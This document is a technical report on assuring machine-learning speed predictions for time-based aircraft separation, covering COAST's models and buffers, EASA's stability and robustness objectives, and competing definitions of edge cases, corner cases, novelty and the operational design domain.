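# Assuring machine-learning predictions in safety-critical air traffic control: stability tests, edge cases, corner cases and novelty checks

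## What the predictor does and what could go wrong

Air traffic controllers guide landing aircraft onto final approach, the last straight stretch of flight before the runway, and keep each one a safe gap behind the aircraft ahead. The smallest safe gap depends on how fast the two aircraft will fly over the last few miles, which nobody knows exactly in advance. Some control tools now predict these speeds with machine learning, using a statistical model fitted to thousands of past landings. The controller sees the result as a mark on the radar screen and uses it to space the aircraft. A badly wrong prediction could bring two aircraft too close together, so anyone who wants to put such a tool into service has to show that errors in the unsafe direction will stay below an agreed rate.

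A well-documented case is COAST, the Calibration of Optimised Approach Spacing Tool from EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that supports air traffic management across Europe. *A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance* (De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and a set of checks on it. The developers change the training data slightly, test the models at the limits of the conditions they were designed for, and feed in values that were not in the training data. What these checks can prove depends on what the models compute and how controllers use the results.

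### Why headwind costs landings

Every aircraft leaves a wake, a pair of rotating columns of air that can roll a lighter aircraft flying into them. Frigerio, De Visscher and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Pairwise Wake Vortex Separations for Arrivals Using Predictive Machine Learning Models*, trace the minimum wake separations on final approach to this danger. The gap depends on the pair. In a recent EUROCONTROL scheme, which Cappellazzo, in *Runway Throughput Enhancement Solutions*, sets out, an Airbus A320 needs 5 nautical miles behind an A380 but only 2 behind a Boeing 757. (A nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres, and a knot is one nautical mile per hour.)

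Apart from the wake constraint, the leader has to land, brake and turn off before the follower can use the runway. The time this takes is the leader's runway occupancy time. To prevent collisions in the air, controllers also have to keep every pair a minimum radar distance apart, whatever the size of the aircraft. International rules let that minimum fall to 2.5 nautical miles only under certain conditions, including that landing aircraft occupy the runway for no more than 50 seconds on average.

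Controllers have traditionally applied wake minima as distances, which are easy to see on a radar screen. But the dangers depend largely on time, because a wake takes time to weaken and drift away, and an aircraft takes time to clear the runway. The difference hardly matters in light wind. In a strong headwind, an aircraft at the same airspeed covers the ground more slowly, so the same 5 miles take longer to fly and fewer aircraft land in an hour. Cappellazzo calculates that an average gap of 90 seconds allows 40 landings an hour, while 100 seconds allows 36. Delays to the first flights of the day then spread to every later flight by the same aircraft.

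Time-based separation fixes the seconds and lets the distance shrink. Llobet Lopez (2021), in *Stepping stones towards a safe AI in aviation*, a EUROCONTROL presentation, equates 5.0 nautical miles in a low headwind and 4.6 in a strong one with the same 122 seconds. Dividing distance by time gives the two ground speeds:

5.0 ÷ 122 × 3,600 ≈ 147.5 knots

4.6 ÷ 122 × 3,600 ≈ 135.7 knots

The stronger wind has reduced the ground speed by about 12 knots. Under the old rule, this pair would have stayed 5.0 miles apart and landed about 133 seconds apart. The preceding slide gives 141 seconds for the same 5.0 miles in strong headwind, which implies a ground speed of only 128 knots. At that speed, an aircraft would cover 4.3 miles in 122 seconds, not 4.6. The two slides cannot describe the same wind, so the numbers are best taken as illustrations. They still give an idea of the stakes, since a steady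 stream of aircraft 141 seconds apart means about 25 landings an hour, and 122 seconds apart means between 29 and 30.

### Two markers on the controller's screen

Controllers cannot work out the right distance for every pair of aircraft in a changing wind, so time-based separation needs a tool that calculates and displays it. The final target distance (FTD) is the separation required when the leading aircraft crosses the runway threshold, the start of the landing runway. The tool shows the FTD as a chevron on the approach path behind the leader.

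By then the gap has usually closed somewhat. Llobet Lopez shows an Airbus A340 slowing from 160 to 135 knots for landing while the A319 behind it is still flying at 160. At a 25-knot difference, the follower gains 0.4 nautical miles every minute. Controllers call this compression, and without a tool they allow for it by experience. A second chevron, farther back, marks the initial target distance (ITD), the larger spacing to set up before the leader slows so that the pair ends up at the FTD. EUROCONTROL calls this second function optimised runway delivery, hence the name TBS-ORD for the whole system. The tool uses the FTD to calculate the ITD, so an FTD that is too short makes the ITD too short as well.

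Both distances depend on a forecast of speed. A tool that cannot predict well how a given aircraft will fly must add a wide margin to be safe, which loses the landings that the time-based rule was meant to recover. The case for machine learning is that better forecasts allow a smaller margin. *Enhanced optimised runway delivery for arrivals (eORD) with machine learning*, a summary by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research, attributes the tighter spacing to more accurate predictions of final approach speed.

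### From recorded flights to a distance

In Llobet Lopez's diagram of the tool, only the trajectory models and the buffer models for the two indicators use machine learning. The radar, the weather feed and the decision logic that combines the results are conventional software.

The trajectory part of COAST predicts time to fly: how many seconds the follower will need from a given distance to the threshold. De Petris and colleagues use one model for each of a set of preset distances, so that one of them, for example, deals only with the last 2 kilometres. Each is an ElasticNet, a restrained form of linear regression. A linear model multiplies every input, such as the headwind or a yes-or-no entry for an aircraft type, by a weight and adds up the results. Ordinary regression picks the weights w that make the squared errors on past flights as small as possible. An ElasticNet minimises the squared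 errors plus a charge for large weights:

Σ (y − w·x)² + λ₁ Σ |w| + λ₂ Σ w²

Here x is the set of inputs for one flight, y is its recorded time, and the developer chooses λ₁ and λ₂. The penalty on the absolute size of the weights drives those of unhelpful inputs to zero. The penalty on their squares keeps the remaining weights moderate and shares weight among inputs that rise and fall together. The result is a simple, fairly readable model of average behaviour.

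Roughly half of all aircraft will fly faster than the average, so a prediction of average behaviour needs an added margin. A second family of models predicts this margin, called the buffer. COAST uses gradient boosting for this, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts cases by a series of simple questions (is the headwind above 15 knots? is the follower a turboprop?) and gives one number for each final group. The trees are built in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The resulting model can pick up combinations that a linear model misses, such as an aircraft type whose speed varies a lot only in strong wind.

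To make training examples for the buffers, the developers use recorded flights to work out what would have happened if the follower had been exactly at the predicted distance. A buffer model has to predict the gap between that outcome and the required separation.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, sets out the live calculation in a worked case within Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. For each arriving pair the FTD calculation runs as follows:

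1. A selector checks whether independent data have shown the models to be good enough for this kind of case. If not, the tool falls back on a simpler and more cautious calculation.
2. The time-to-fly models predict a profile for the follower, seconds against distance.
3. The tool reads off the profile the distance that corresponds to each required time, which gives a first estimate for every constraint. It also works out an average speed, which the buffer models take as an input.
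4. The buffer models predict a margin for each constraint, and the tool adds it to the estimate.
5. For wake, the tool takes the largest of the resulting distances but never more than the old distance-based minimum.
6. The displayed FTD is the largest of three values: the wake distance, the distance needed for runway occupancy and the radar minimum.

The last two steps limit the harm a bad prediction can do. The marker cannot fall below the radar minimum, even if the predicted distance is shorter, and the wake part cannot exceed what controllers applied before, even if the prediction is longer. Between those limits, the display depends on the models.

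Machine-learning developers divide their records so that they can test a model on flights that were not used to build it. They fit the model to the training data, use validation data to choose settings such as λ₁ and λ₂, and keep the test data for a final evaluation. COAST needs one more independent set for the rules that the selector applies in step 1. De Petris and colleagues would ideally also train the time-to-fly models and the buffer models on separate flights, but in TBS-ORD the two share one set. A model's errors tend to be smaller on the flights it was fitted to than on new ones, so the buffers can be too small. The independent check should catch this, but more cases would then go to the cautious fallback.

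### What a 2% error rate means

This example uses an invented airport and invented numbers to make the arithmetic easier to follow. The airport has records of 60,000 arrival pairs, with headwinds from 0 to 40 knots, and its air traffic provider has set a target error rate of 2%. The developers use 36,000 pairs for fitting and tuning the models, 12,000 for the selector's rules and 12,000 for the final test.

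Let X stand for the features of a pair, such as aircraft type and wind. Let Y be the distance the follower turns out to have needed in order to land the required number of seconds after the leader. The prediction is f(X) and the buffer is b(X). An error is a case in which prediction plus buffer falls short of the need, and the error rate is the probability of that:

error rate = P( f(X) + b(X) < Y )

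Predicting too small a distance is unsafe. So is predicting too long a time to fly, because a follower that arrives sooner than predicted has been placed too close to the aircraft ahead. De Petris and colleagues allow for the unsafe error to be in either direction, depending on the quantity predicted.

The shortfall of the bare prediction is R = Y − f(X), and an error happens exactly when R is larger than the buffer. To keep errors to at most 2%, the buffer must be at least as large as R in at least 98% of cases. The smallest such buffer is, by definition, the 0.98 quantile of R. In general, a target error rate of α requires the 1 − α quantile. The usual way to make a boosted model predict this quantile is to change the penalty used in training. For the 0.98 quantile, each mile by which the buffer is too small is penalised 49 times as heavily as each mile by which it is too large (0.98 against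 0.02), so the average penalty is lowest at that quantile.

For one pair at the invented airport, the requirement is 122 seconds and the predicted ground speed is 135.7 knots, which gives a first estimate of 4.6 nautical miles. If the buffer model adds 0.2 miles, the total is 4.8. The old minimum for this pair is 5.0 miles and the other constraints require less than 4.8, so the screen shows 4.8. If the follower flies at 140 knots, it needs 4.74 miles, which the buffer covers. At 145 knots it needs 4.91 miles, so an aircraft exactly on the marker crosses the threshold about three seconds early and counts towards the 2%.

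A buffer failure is not an accident and does not necessarily even breach separation, because the error rate describes a follower placed exactly on the marker and controllers normally leave some extra margin. A buffer that never failed would have to be so large that the tool would be useless, so De Petris and colleagues have the service provider choose an error rate in agreement with the regulator, for instance from the under-spacing already seen at the airport. They also require the rate to be homogeneous, meaning about the same for every combination of conditions. Otherwise the buffer could fail constantly for a rare aircraft type while the common types kept the average down.

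The single 2% is a simplification. The actual rule for wake separation, as EASA reports it, compares two distributions of time gaps at three points. The developers first record the time gaps that the old distance rule produces in low wind and note the median, 10th percentile and 1st percentile. With followers exactly on the FTD, in any wind, no more than 50% of pairs may then fall below that median, no more than 10% below the 10th percentile and no more than 1% below the 1st. By the same reasoning as before, the three buffer models should target the 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99 quantiles. A fourth buffer model covers runway occupancy.

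The weakness is that high quantiles depend on few flights. Among 300 training examples of an uncommon type, only six lie beyond the 0.98 quantile, and the size of that type's buffer depends largely on those six. If the model predicts the 0.97 quantile instead, unsafe errors rise by half, from 2 in 100 to 3 in 100.

### Three hazards, and how much the controller can catch

EUROCONTROL has carried out a generic safety assessment of TBS-ORD, which each provider must follow with a local one. EASA's summary of it lists three hazards:

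- **Wake turbulence encounter.** Under the distance rule a headwind gave followers extra seconds for the wake to weaken. Time-based separation takes those seconds away, so some pairs meet a younger wake than they do today.
- **Runway collision.** With aircraft closer together, the leader may still be on the runway when the follower needs its clearance to land.
- **Mid-air collision.** Aircraft set closer together may come within the radar minimum.

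All three hazards come from spacing aircraft more closely and would exist with any method of prediction. Machine learning adds one more possible cause, which is that the following aircraft exceeds the speed the model predicted by more than the buffer. The standard to meet is "as safe as before", and the assessment turns the hazards into nine criteria. Most of these require that a given kind of conflict be no more likely per approach than under the distance rule.

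A wrong number is harder to deal with than a missing one. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution PJ.02-01-04 SPR-INTEROP/OSED for V3* (2022), a safety assessment of new separation schemes for arrivals, lists the loss of the separation indicator and its undetected corruption as separate hazards. Controllers notice at once when the chevrons vanish and can go back to using distances, but a chevron drawn at 4.5 miles instead of 4.9 looks normal. The tool has alerts, including one for when a follower is catching up too fast, but an alert based on a faulty FTD would presumably come late.

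EASA's classification of the tool depends on this reliance. In its scheme, Level 1 is assistance to a human, Level 2 is human-machine teaming, and Level 3 is advanced automation. TBS-ORD counts as Level 1 because the controller keeps full authority over the traffic and the system neither shares nor negotiates tasks. Within Level 1, the FTD falls under 1A, the lower grade, because controllers have always been given the minimum separation and now read it from a screen instead of a table. The ITD is new, and controllers must rely on the system for it because they are neither used to working it out themselves nor trained to do so, which puts it in Level 1B. A system takes the level of its highest part, so the whole tool is 1B.

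"Assistance" here means that controllers make the decisions, which does not ensure that they could spot a mistake. They may space a pair wider or tighter than the ITD as long as the FTD holds, but they have no independent way of checking the FTD. On a separate scale of automation, Llobet Lopez rated the FTD as fully automated for gathering and analysing information, and as having a low level of automatic decision-making even for choosing the separation. Assurance therefore depends mostly on evidence gathered before the tool enters service.

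### The claimed gain, and where such tools are in use

De Petris and colleagues report that a separation tool and COAST together increase landings at busy hours by up to 5% in low wind, and by more in strong wind. On a runway that handles 36 arrivals an hour, 5% is just under two extra landings. The figure is the developers' own, and because it covers both together, it does not show how much the machine learning adds to a time-based tool with a simpler speed model.

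Time-based separation has been in service for more than a decade. NATS, the main British air traffic provider, introduced it at Heathrow in 2015 with Intelligent Approach, a tool it developed with the technology company Leidos, and credits the time-based spacing with cutting headwind delays by more than 60% (NATS, 2025). In 2021, Heathrow was still the only airport in a SESAR survey using time-based separation (SESAR Joint Undertaking, *ATM Master Plan Level 3 Implementation Report 2022*, 2022). Toronto Pearson adopted Intelligent Approach in 2022 and Amsterdam Schiphol in early 2023 (NATS, *Intelligent Approach now fully incorporated in Indra ATM Systems to increase capacity*). Gatwick began using it on 26 March 2025 (CAPA - Centre for Aviation, *UK NATS deploys Leidos Intelligent Approach tool at London Gatwick Airport*, 2025), and three Saudi airports are due to get it under a May 2025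 contract (Airport Industry-News, *NATS improves punctuality and cuts emissions with new Heathrow separation standard*).

COAST is at an earlier stage. Cappellazzo's deployment overview names no airport where COAST-trained models guide live traffic. It lists Heathrow, Amsterdam and Gatwick as the users of time-based separation, and all three run Intelligent Approach. It also lists nine more places with interest or plans, including Vienna, Dublin, Zurich and Paris Charles de Gaulle. EUROCONTROL's *LSSIP 2025* (2026), its yearly review of Austria's progress, lists Vienna's project as "planned" and 0% complete at the end of 2025. NATS's *Pairwise Separation* calls Intelligent Approach the only time-based tool in the world proven in operation. NATS sells the tool, but nothing in Cappellazzo's overview contradicts the claim.

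EUROCONTROL offers COAST as a service that builds models for each airport from that airport's own flights and weather. Cramet (2024), in *AI for the Aviation Network*, notes that having to retrain at every site "remains a constraint". A new airport has different runways, airlines and winds, so the models trained there need their own tests.

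## What must be shown, and what the terms mean

EASA's concept paper (Issue 02, March 2024) drafts a list of what such tests should show. It contains numbered objectives for machine learning in aviation, most with a note on the evidence a developer could offer. EASA presents these objectives, which are not law, as a first usable set for developers to work with until binding rules arrive.

The most important objectives for a predictor like COAST belong to learning assurance, the planned activities by which developers show that they have found and corrected errors in the data, the training and the trained model. With ordinary aviation software, engineers write requirements and trace the code back to them. A trained model's weights are learned from data rather than written by engineers, so the evidence has to come from the data, the training process and the finished model's behaviour.

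### Generalisation, stability and robustness

The most convincing evidence would be a mathematical limit on how badly a model can do on new flights. EASA does ask for one, under the name of a generalisation bound, and gives a classic example. Let N be the number of training examples and d the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is (for a linear model, roughly the number of weights). With probability at least 1 − p, the gap between the error rate in development and the error rate in operation is then smaller than

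√[ (d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/p)) / N ]

Suppose the invented airport fits a linear model with d = 50 to its 36,000 training pairs and sets p at 5%. The bound is then about 0.10, so an error rate of 2% in development would guarantee only that the rate in operation stays below 12%, which is useless for a 2% target. Boosted trees are more flexible and would have a looser bound. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large models are often too loose to help, and suggests that developers can meanwhile derive them from a large separate test set.

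Testing a model on past landings measures its average performance in similar conditions. It shows little about how the model would differ if it had been trained on slightly different records, how it responds to a noisy wind sensor, or how it performs in very rare conditions. Objectives LM-11, LM-12 and LM-13 address these gaps.

LM-11 requires the developer to provide an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability, which means whether retraining on slightly changed data gives nearly the same predictions. EASA's examples of changes include replaced data points, added noise and wrong labels (in COAST, a label would be a recorded flying time). The developer may also need to vary the random starting point of the training, the optimisation method or the settings. For COAST's time-to-fly models, the starting point and optimisation method matter little with ElasticNet, because the formula has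 a single best set of weights whenever λ₂ is above zero, and a correct solver will find it from any starting point. Boosted trees are less certain to be stable, because a small change in the data can change an early split and therefore every tree that follows.

EASA sets no threshold for this. Under another objective, LM-02, developers choose their own stability and robustness metrics and acceptable levels, and record them in the planning documents. For instance, a provider might decide that retraining may not change any prediction by more than 0.1 nautical miles. The strictness of the objective therefore depends on the level that the developer chooses and the regulator accepts.

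For LM-12 the trained model stays fixed and the input changes. EASA defines the stability of a model f as follows, for two inputs x and x′ and two small positive numbers δ and ε:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

If the inputs differ by less than δ, the outputs must differ by less than ε. For the pair at the invented airport that needs 122 seconds, one knot of ground speed changes the distance flown by 122 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 0.034 nautical miles, so a wind reading that is off by 2 knots should move the first estimate by about 0.07 miles. In a linear model, halving the wind error halves the shift, but a tree's output can jump. If a split at 15 knots separates a buffer of 0.2 miles from one of 0.4, a change from 14.9 to 15.1 knots moves the marker by 0.2 miles, and so does a change a hundred times smaller across the split. Such a split is a singular point, where a function is undefined or stops being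 well-behaved, for instance because it has no slope there.

The evidence for LM-12 is a set of verification cases with the disturbances that the developer expects in operation, such as sensor noise, at sizes realistic for the operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the set of ranges, distributions and combinations of input conditions for which the developers designed the component. The cases must cover the whole ODD, including singular points, edge cases and corner cases as well as ordinary data.

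A stable model can still be wrong. A predictor that returned 5.0 miles for every pair would pass LM-11 and LM-12 perfectly. LM-13 adds robustness, which means that the model keeps up its performance in adverse conditions. Here EASA expects tests at singular points and in edge or corner cases, plus two further groups:

- **Out-of-distribution cases.** These come from a different distribution than the training data, for example from a later year or another place.
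- **Adversarial cases.** These do not follow from any requirement, and the developer picks them because they may upset the model. Optimisation software can search for them, and the developer can then add them to the training data and retrain.

EASA also considers formal methods promising for LM-13. These are mathematical proofs about a model's output over a range of inputs, but so far they work only for small regions. Developers then repeat the stability and robustness checks on the converted version of the model that will run on the operational computer. They must also confirm that the stability checks covered the whole ODD and that the performance tests covered every pair of ODD parameters. Covering pairs is a modest demand, since a test plan can do so without setting three parameters to their limits at once.

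COAST's check with altered training data is relevant to LM-11, its border tests to LM-12 and LM-13, and its tests on unseen values to the out-of-distribution part of LM-13. All of these are spot checks. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, point out that no finite set of tests can certify a model over the whole of a large input space. They avoid this problem for a collision-avoidance system because a very large table already gives the correct advice for each situation. They train a neural network to reproduce the table and compare the two at every grid point. Wherever the network is wrong, they store the right answer in a small extra table, which the system checks first. The best networks matched at least 97% of the entries, and the extra table corrected the rest. The guarantee does not cover inputs between the grid points.

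No such table exists for final approach, where the right distance depends on how a particular crew will fly. The developer has to rely on samples, so it matters which samples count as unusual enough to need their own tests.

### Rare values or border values

The sources define "edge case" and "corner case" differently. EASA defines an edge case as a situation in which one parameter of the operational design domain (ODD) has a value that rarely occurs, and a corner case as one in which at least two parameters have such values. De Petris and colleagues define an edge case as having one feature on the border of the ODD. Their feasible corner case has most or all of its features on the border and could occur in operation.

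Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, also classify all possible data by position. They describe an ODD by listing parameters with their permitted values and, where relevant, how often each value occurs, whereas makers of self-driving cars usually describe one through driving scenarios. Their edge case has exactly one parameter at its minimum or maximum. Their printed definition of a corner case requires "at least one", which would make every edge case a corner case too. They probably meant "at least two", because they also call the categories disjoint and place feasible corner cases at the vertices of the ODD.

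Each approach leaves something for the developer to decide. Rarity requires a threshold. For a continuous quantity it also requires bands, because every exact value is rare. Hardly any two arrivals, for example, have a headwind of exactly 17.32 knots. EASA does not prescribe the width of the bands or the share below which a band counts as rare. If 0.4% of the invented airport's pairs had a headwind of 30 knots or more, a band from 30 to 40 knots would look rare. But a band from 20 to 40 knots might hold 10% of all pairs, and headwinds above 30 knots would then no longer count as an edge case.

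Defining corner cases by where values fall in a feature's range works badly for categories. COAST's yes-or-no entries for aircraft types can only be 0 or 1, the two ends of the range. Taken literally, the definition would put most of every arrival's features on the border and make every arrival a corner case. It makes sense only for features with a natural order, such as wind or temperature.

Whether an input is an edge case also depends on which part of the system the developer is testing. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a model for take-off. The component that contains the model must work at airfields as low as 1,300 feet below sea level, but the developers restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above because they have too little data from below sea level. A take-off at sea level is therefore an edge case for the model but an ordinary case for the component.

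COAST has the same kind of nesting. The selector's yes-or-no rules, called coverage functions, determine the feature values or groups for which the tool uses the model. De Petris and colleagues note that these rules in effect define the ODD of the predictive models from data. If a rule at the invented airport rejected headwinds above 32 knots, the tool would still handle a 40-knot headwind with its fallback, the conservative strategy. The model's own ODD would end at 32 knots, and the tests of the model would have to move to that limit.

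### Impossible data, wrong data and missing parameters

An outlier lies outside the range of at least one ODD parameter. At the invented airport, a headwind of 44 knots is an outlier. Software can easily catch it by comparing the reading with the limit.

An infeasible corner case is a combination of extreme values that falls outside the component's intended use, although each value alone may be acceptable. The take-off model of Kaakai and colleagues accepts speeds from zero and altitudes up to 15,000 feet, but an aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet is infeasible because no airport has a runway that high. They treat such cases as a special kind of outlier. Weather combinations are harder to judge. If the invented airport has never recorded a 40-knot headwind at 35 °C, the combination may still be possible, and a developer who labels it infeasible removes it from the test plan. The label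 needs a physical or operational reason as well as a lack of recorded cases.

An inlier, in EASA's sense, is a wrong value that looks right because an error in data processing has put it inside the ODD. EASA's example is a Fahrenheit temperature in a Celsius field. At the invented airport, a weather feed might send a headwind of 20 kilometres per hour, about 10.8 knots, and the tool might read it as 20 knots. The model would then underestimate the follower's speed by about 9 knots, making the 122-second distance 0.31 miles too short, which is more than the 0.2-mile buffer from the earlier example. A range check would not detect the error. Kaakai and colleagues suggest cross-checking against an independent source, such as a second wind measurement.

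"Novelty" causes the most confusion. De Petris and colleagues use it for a feature value that is absent from the training data, such as a new aircraft type. EASA uses it for data that falls inside the ODD as written but would fall outside it if a missing parameter were added. Kaakai and colleagues use the term in nearly the same way as EASA.

Crews of some turboprops, for example, fly the approach faster in icing conditions. Suppose the invented airport's ODD includes aircraft type, wind and temperature as parameters but not ice, and the training records come from ice-free approaches. A turboprop with ice on its wings then has normal values for every parameter but arrives sooner than predicted. If the developers had thought of ice, they would have limited the ODD to approaches without it.

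These two kinds of novelty need different safeguards. A tool can detect a new aircraft type by checking a list, and then switch to the conservative strategy. It cannot detect a missing parameter this way because, as Kaakai and colleagues observe, if the tool could recognise the condition, the developers would already have made it a parameter. A missing parameter sometimes produces an output outside the plausible range, but the main defence is to compile the list of parameters carefully before training. Successful "novelty tests" may therefore show only that the tool detects new aircraft types.

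Below, "edge case" and "corner case" refer to the border of the ODD, and "unseen value" replaces the COAST paper's "novelty".

### Five arrivals, classified twice

Suppose the invented airport's ODD has three parameters: a headwind of 0 to 40 knots, a temperature of −10 to 35 °C, and a follower type from a fixed list of 40. To apply EASA's definitions, the developers call a value rare if its band contains less than 1% of the 60,000 recorded pairs.

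| Arrival | In the records | COAST terms | EASA terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A320, no headwind, 15 °C | 5,400 pairs (9%) without headwind | Edge case | Nominal (ordinary) |
| Uncommon business jet, 12 knots, 15 °C | 150 pairs (0.25%) with this type | Ordinary | Edge case |
| Airbus A320, 40 knots, −10 °C | 240 pairs (0.4%) at 30 knots or more, 300 (0.5%) below −5 °C | Feasible corner case | Corner case |
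| New aircraft type, 12 knots, 15 °C | No pairs with this type | Unseen value | Outlier, because the type is not on the list |
| Turboprop with ice on its wings, 8 knots, 2 °C | Type, wind and temperature all common | Ordinary | Novelty |

Only the A320 in a cold gale gets the same kind of label twice. The entry for the new type also depends on how the developers wrote the ODD. If they had specified "any medium jet" instead of a list, a new medium jet would be inside the ODD, so it would count as data the model had not seen during development rather than as an outlier.

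Suppose a developer plans tests by position only. The plan covers eight conditions for the A320: both ends of the wind range, both ends of the temperature range, and the four combinations of those extremes. It meets the COAST definitions but never includes the business jet. The buffer is most doubtful for that jet, because if 90 of its 150 pairs went into training, only about two of those 90 lie beyond the 0.98 quantile.

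A second developer plans by rarity and tests uncommon aircraft types, strong winds and low temperatures. This plan covers the business jet but omits calm air, because calm is common. A test set with plenty of calm arrivals will show whether the average error there is acceptable, but it may not show what happens when a small sensor error turns a headwind of zero into a tailwind of one knot. That reading is outside the ODD, so the tool should switch to the conservative strategy. The switch has to work every time, because 9% of arrivals are right at this border.

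Neither plan includes the turboprop with ice. EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". Both developers could honestly answer yes. A regulator would learn more by asking which definition and threshold each developer used.

A sensible test plan covers border values of ordered features and rare values of every feature, then combinations of them. Few recorded flights match these combinations. If aircraft type and wind were independent, the 60,000 pairs would contain on average 60,000 × 0.0025 × 0.004 = 0.6 arrivals of the business jet in a headwind of 30 knots or more. EASA prefers real test data but allows synthetic data to complement it, for instance at the limits.

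The two ways of choosing tests reflect two requirements for the data. Completeness means that the data cover the combinations in the ODD, and representativeness means that they follow the distribution the ODD prescribes. A representative data set contains few extreme cases because such cases are rare. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) finds that the literature still lacks a comprehensive process for meeting both requirements at once.

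### Where the rules stand

The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and EASA is now adapting aviation rules to it. On 10 November 2025, the agency published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains draft detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA intends it to address the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The full title, given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), also includes acceptable means of compliance, which are methods a regulator will accept as proof.

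Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported a three-month consultation, which has since closed, and a second proposal, due in 2026, to apply the general framework to each branch of aviation. The list of recent AI work that EASA presented in September 2026 does not include this proposal. EASA's terms of reference list the regulations on air traffic management and ground equipment among those affected, so the outcome should affect both the providers that use a spacing tool and the companies that build it.

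EASA is also revising the concept paper, and published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 automation, and was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). An unofficial summary of its opening chapters, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes the ODD as a "proxy" for the traceability of ordinary software, because the developer cannot trace an output to a written rule but can show that it arose within declared limits. If so, it is even more important to describe those limits exactly.

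This report uses the definitions and objective numbers from Issue 02. A developer who starts a test plan now needs to compare them with both later drafts, because a new definition of "edge case" or "novelty" would change which flights need testing. The expected evidence may also change, because Issue 02 left the details of LM-13 to be refined with results from MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning. EASA now lists MLEAP among its deliverables and activities.

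The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly preparing ARP6983/ED-324, an industry standard that sets out a process for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use machine learning. Christensen and colleagues, who cite it under the older number AS6983, still called it forthcoming in August 2026. Kaakai and colleagues wrote their definitions as reference terms for this standard, and listed time-based separation among the applications where practitioners were trying them out. If the final text keeps their border-based definition of an edge case while EASA keeps its rarity-based one, European developers will have to satisfy both.

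The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has issued initial guidance, as Christensen and colleagues note, but considers proposals case by case. So a developer has to agree with the FAA on the evidence for each project, and it would help to settle the meaning of "edge case" in the same discussion.

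## Setting the domain and checking the error rate group by group

Edge cases, corner cases and outliers all depend on the limits of the operational design domain (ODD), so developers must set those limits before planning the tests. With COAST, they set them twice, before and after training. Before training, they choose the parameters and ranges, which determine what data they collect. After training, they use fresh flights to check which groups the models predict well enough, and leave the rest to the conservative strategy.

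### Choosing the parameters

EASA starts from the operational domain, the conditions in which the whole system has to work, and asks developers to trace the model's parameters back to it. The model's ranges are often narrower than the system's, as in the take-off example, but are occasionally wider if data from beyond a limit improve the model's performance. The range of one parameter may also depend on the value of another.

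In EASA's worked case, the COAST developers define a separate ODD for each of three inputs to the time-to-fly models: the follower's radar track, its flight data and the weather. They use local expertise and an analysis of past data, and discard the outliers. Discarding is riskier for tracks than for the other two inputs. A live tool can check the aircraft type and the wind before it makes a prediction, but it can't check the full track, which includes the miles it is supposed to predict. Suppose the developers at the invented airport delete 60 test tracks as radar faults when they were unusually fast approaches, and the tool's predictions for all 60 were errors. If the remaining 12,000 pairs contain 240 errors, the measured rate is 2%, but the true rate is 300 in 12,060, or about 2.5%.

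Developers can rely mainly on expertise to choose the parameters, as in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025). They first describe how people will use the system and in what surroundings. They then decide which attributes of those surroundings matter to the model, either because they limit a physical quantity or because they affect how often different values occur. A table records each attribute's range, its distribution and, where possible, the sensor that supplies it. The developers then convert the attributes into the model's inputs. A vertical collision-avoidance model, for instance, needs the difference in altitude between two aircraft rather than the altitude of each. Independent experts review the result.

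For a model that gives horizontal collision-avoidance advice, this method produced 16 attributes, compared with six in an ODD that the MLEAP project had defined for the same task. One addition was aircraft type, without which the training data could have included helicopters. A longer list is not necessarily better, and the distribution column stayed empty for every attribute except constants because the distributions depend on data not yet collected. The method's advantage is that experts can name conditions missing from the records. At the invented airport, someone who knows turboprops could add icing to the list, which an analysis of records without an icing field would not reveal.

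### Drawing the boundary from data

Experts are less good at describing how parameters combine. Suppose strong headwinds at the invented airport occur only in cold weather, and very hot weather occurs only with light wind. Separate ranges for wind and temperature would still allow a 40-knot headwind at 35 °C. A convex hull, the tightest shape without dents around all the recorded points, excludes that combination. However, it includes every point on a straight line between any two recorded conditions, even where the line crosses a region with no data.

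Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build a boundary that follows the data more closely. Each recorded condition xᵢ becomes the centre of a bell-shaped function aᵢ(x), called a kernel, which equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. The function is wide where recorded conditions lie close together and narrow around an isolated one. The method then combines all N functions into one score between 0 and 1:

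a(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x)) × (1 − a₂(x)) × … × (1 − a_N(x))

If three nearby records contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.73. A condition is inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The developers use held-back records to set the threshold so that a new condition of the same kind as the recorded ones has at most a chosen chance, say 10%, of scoring below it. If they also know of conditions that do not belong in the domain, the method shrinks the kernels around those conditions until they score low enough.

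The researchers tried this on data for vertical collision avoidance from which they had excluded one region. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the test points from that region. The kernel method accepted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% when the researchers marked points from the region as excluded. But with a threshold set for 10% false exclusions, the method recognised only 59% of the test points that belonged to the known vertical domain, and 46% for a horizontal system, because the recorded data did not cover large parts of either domain.

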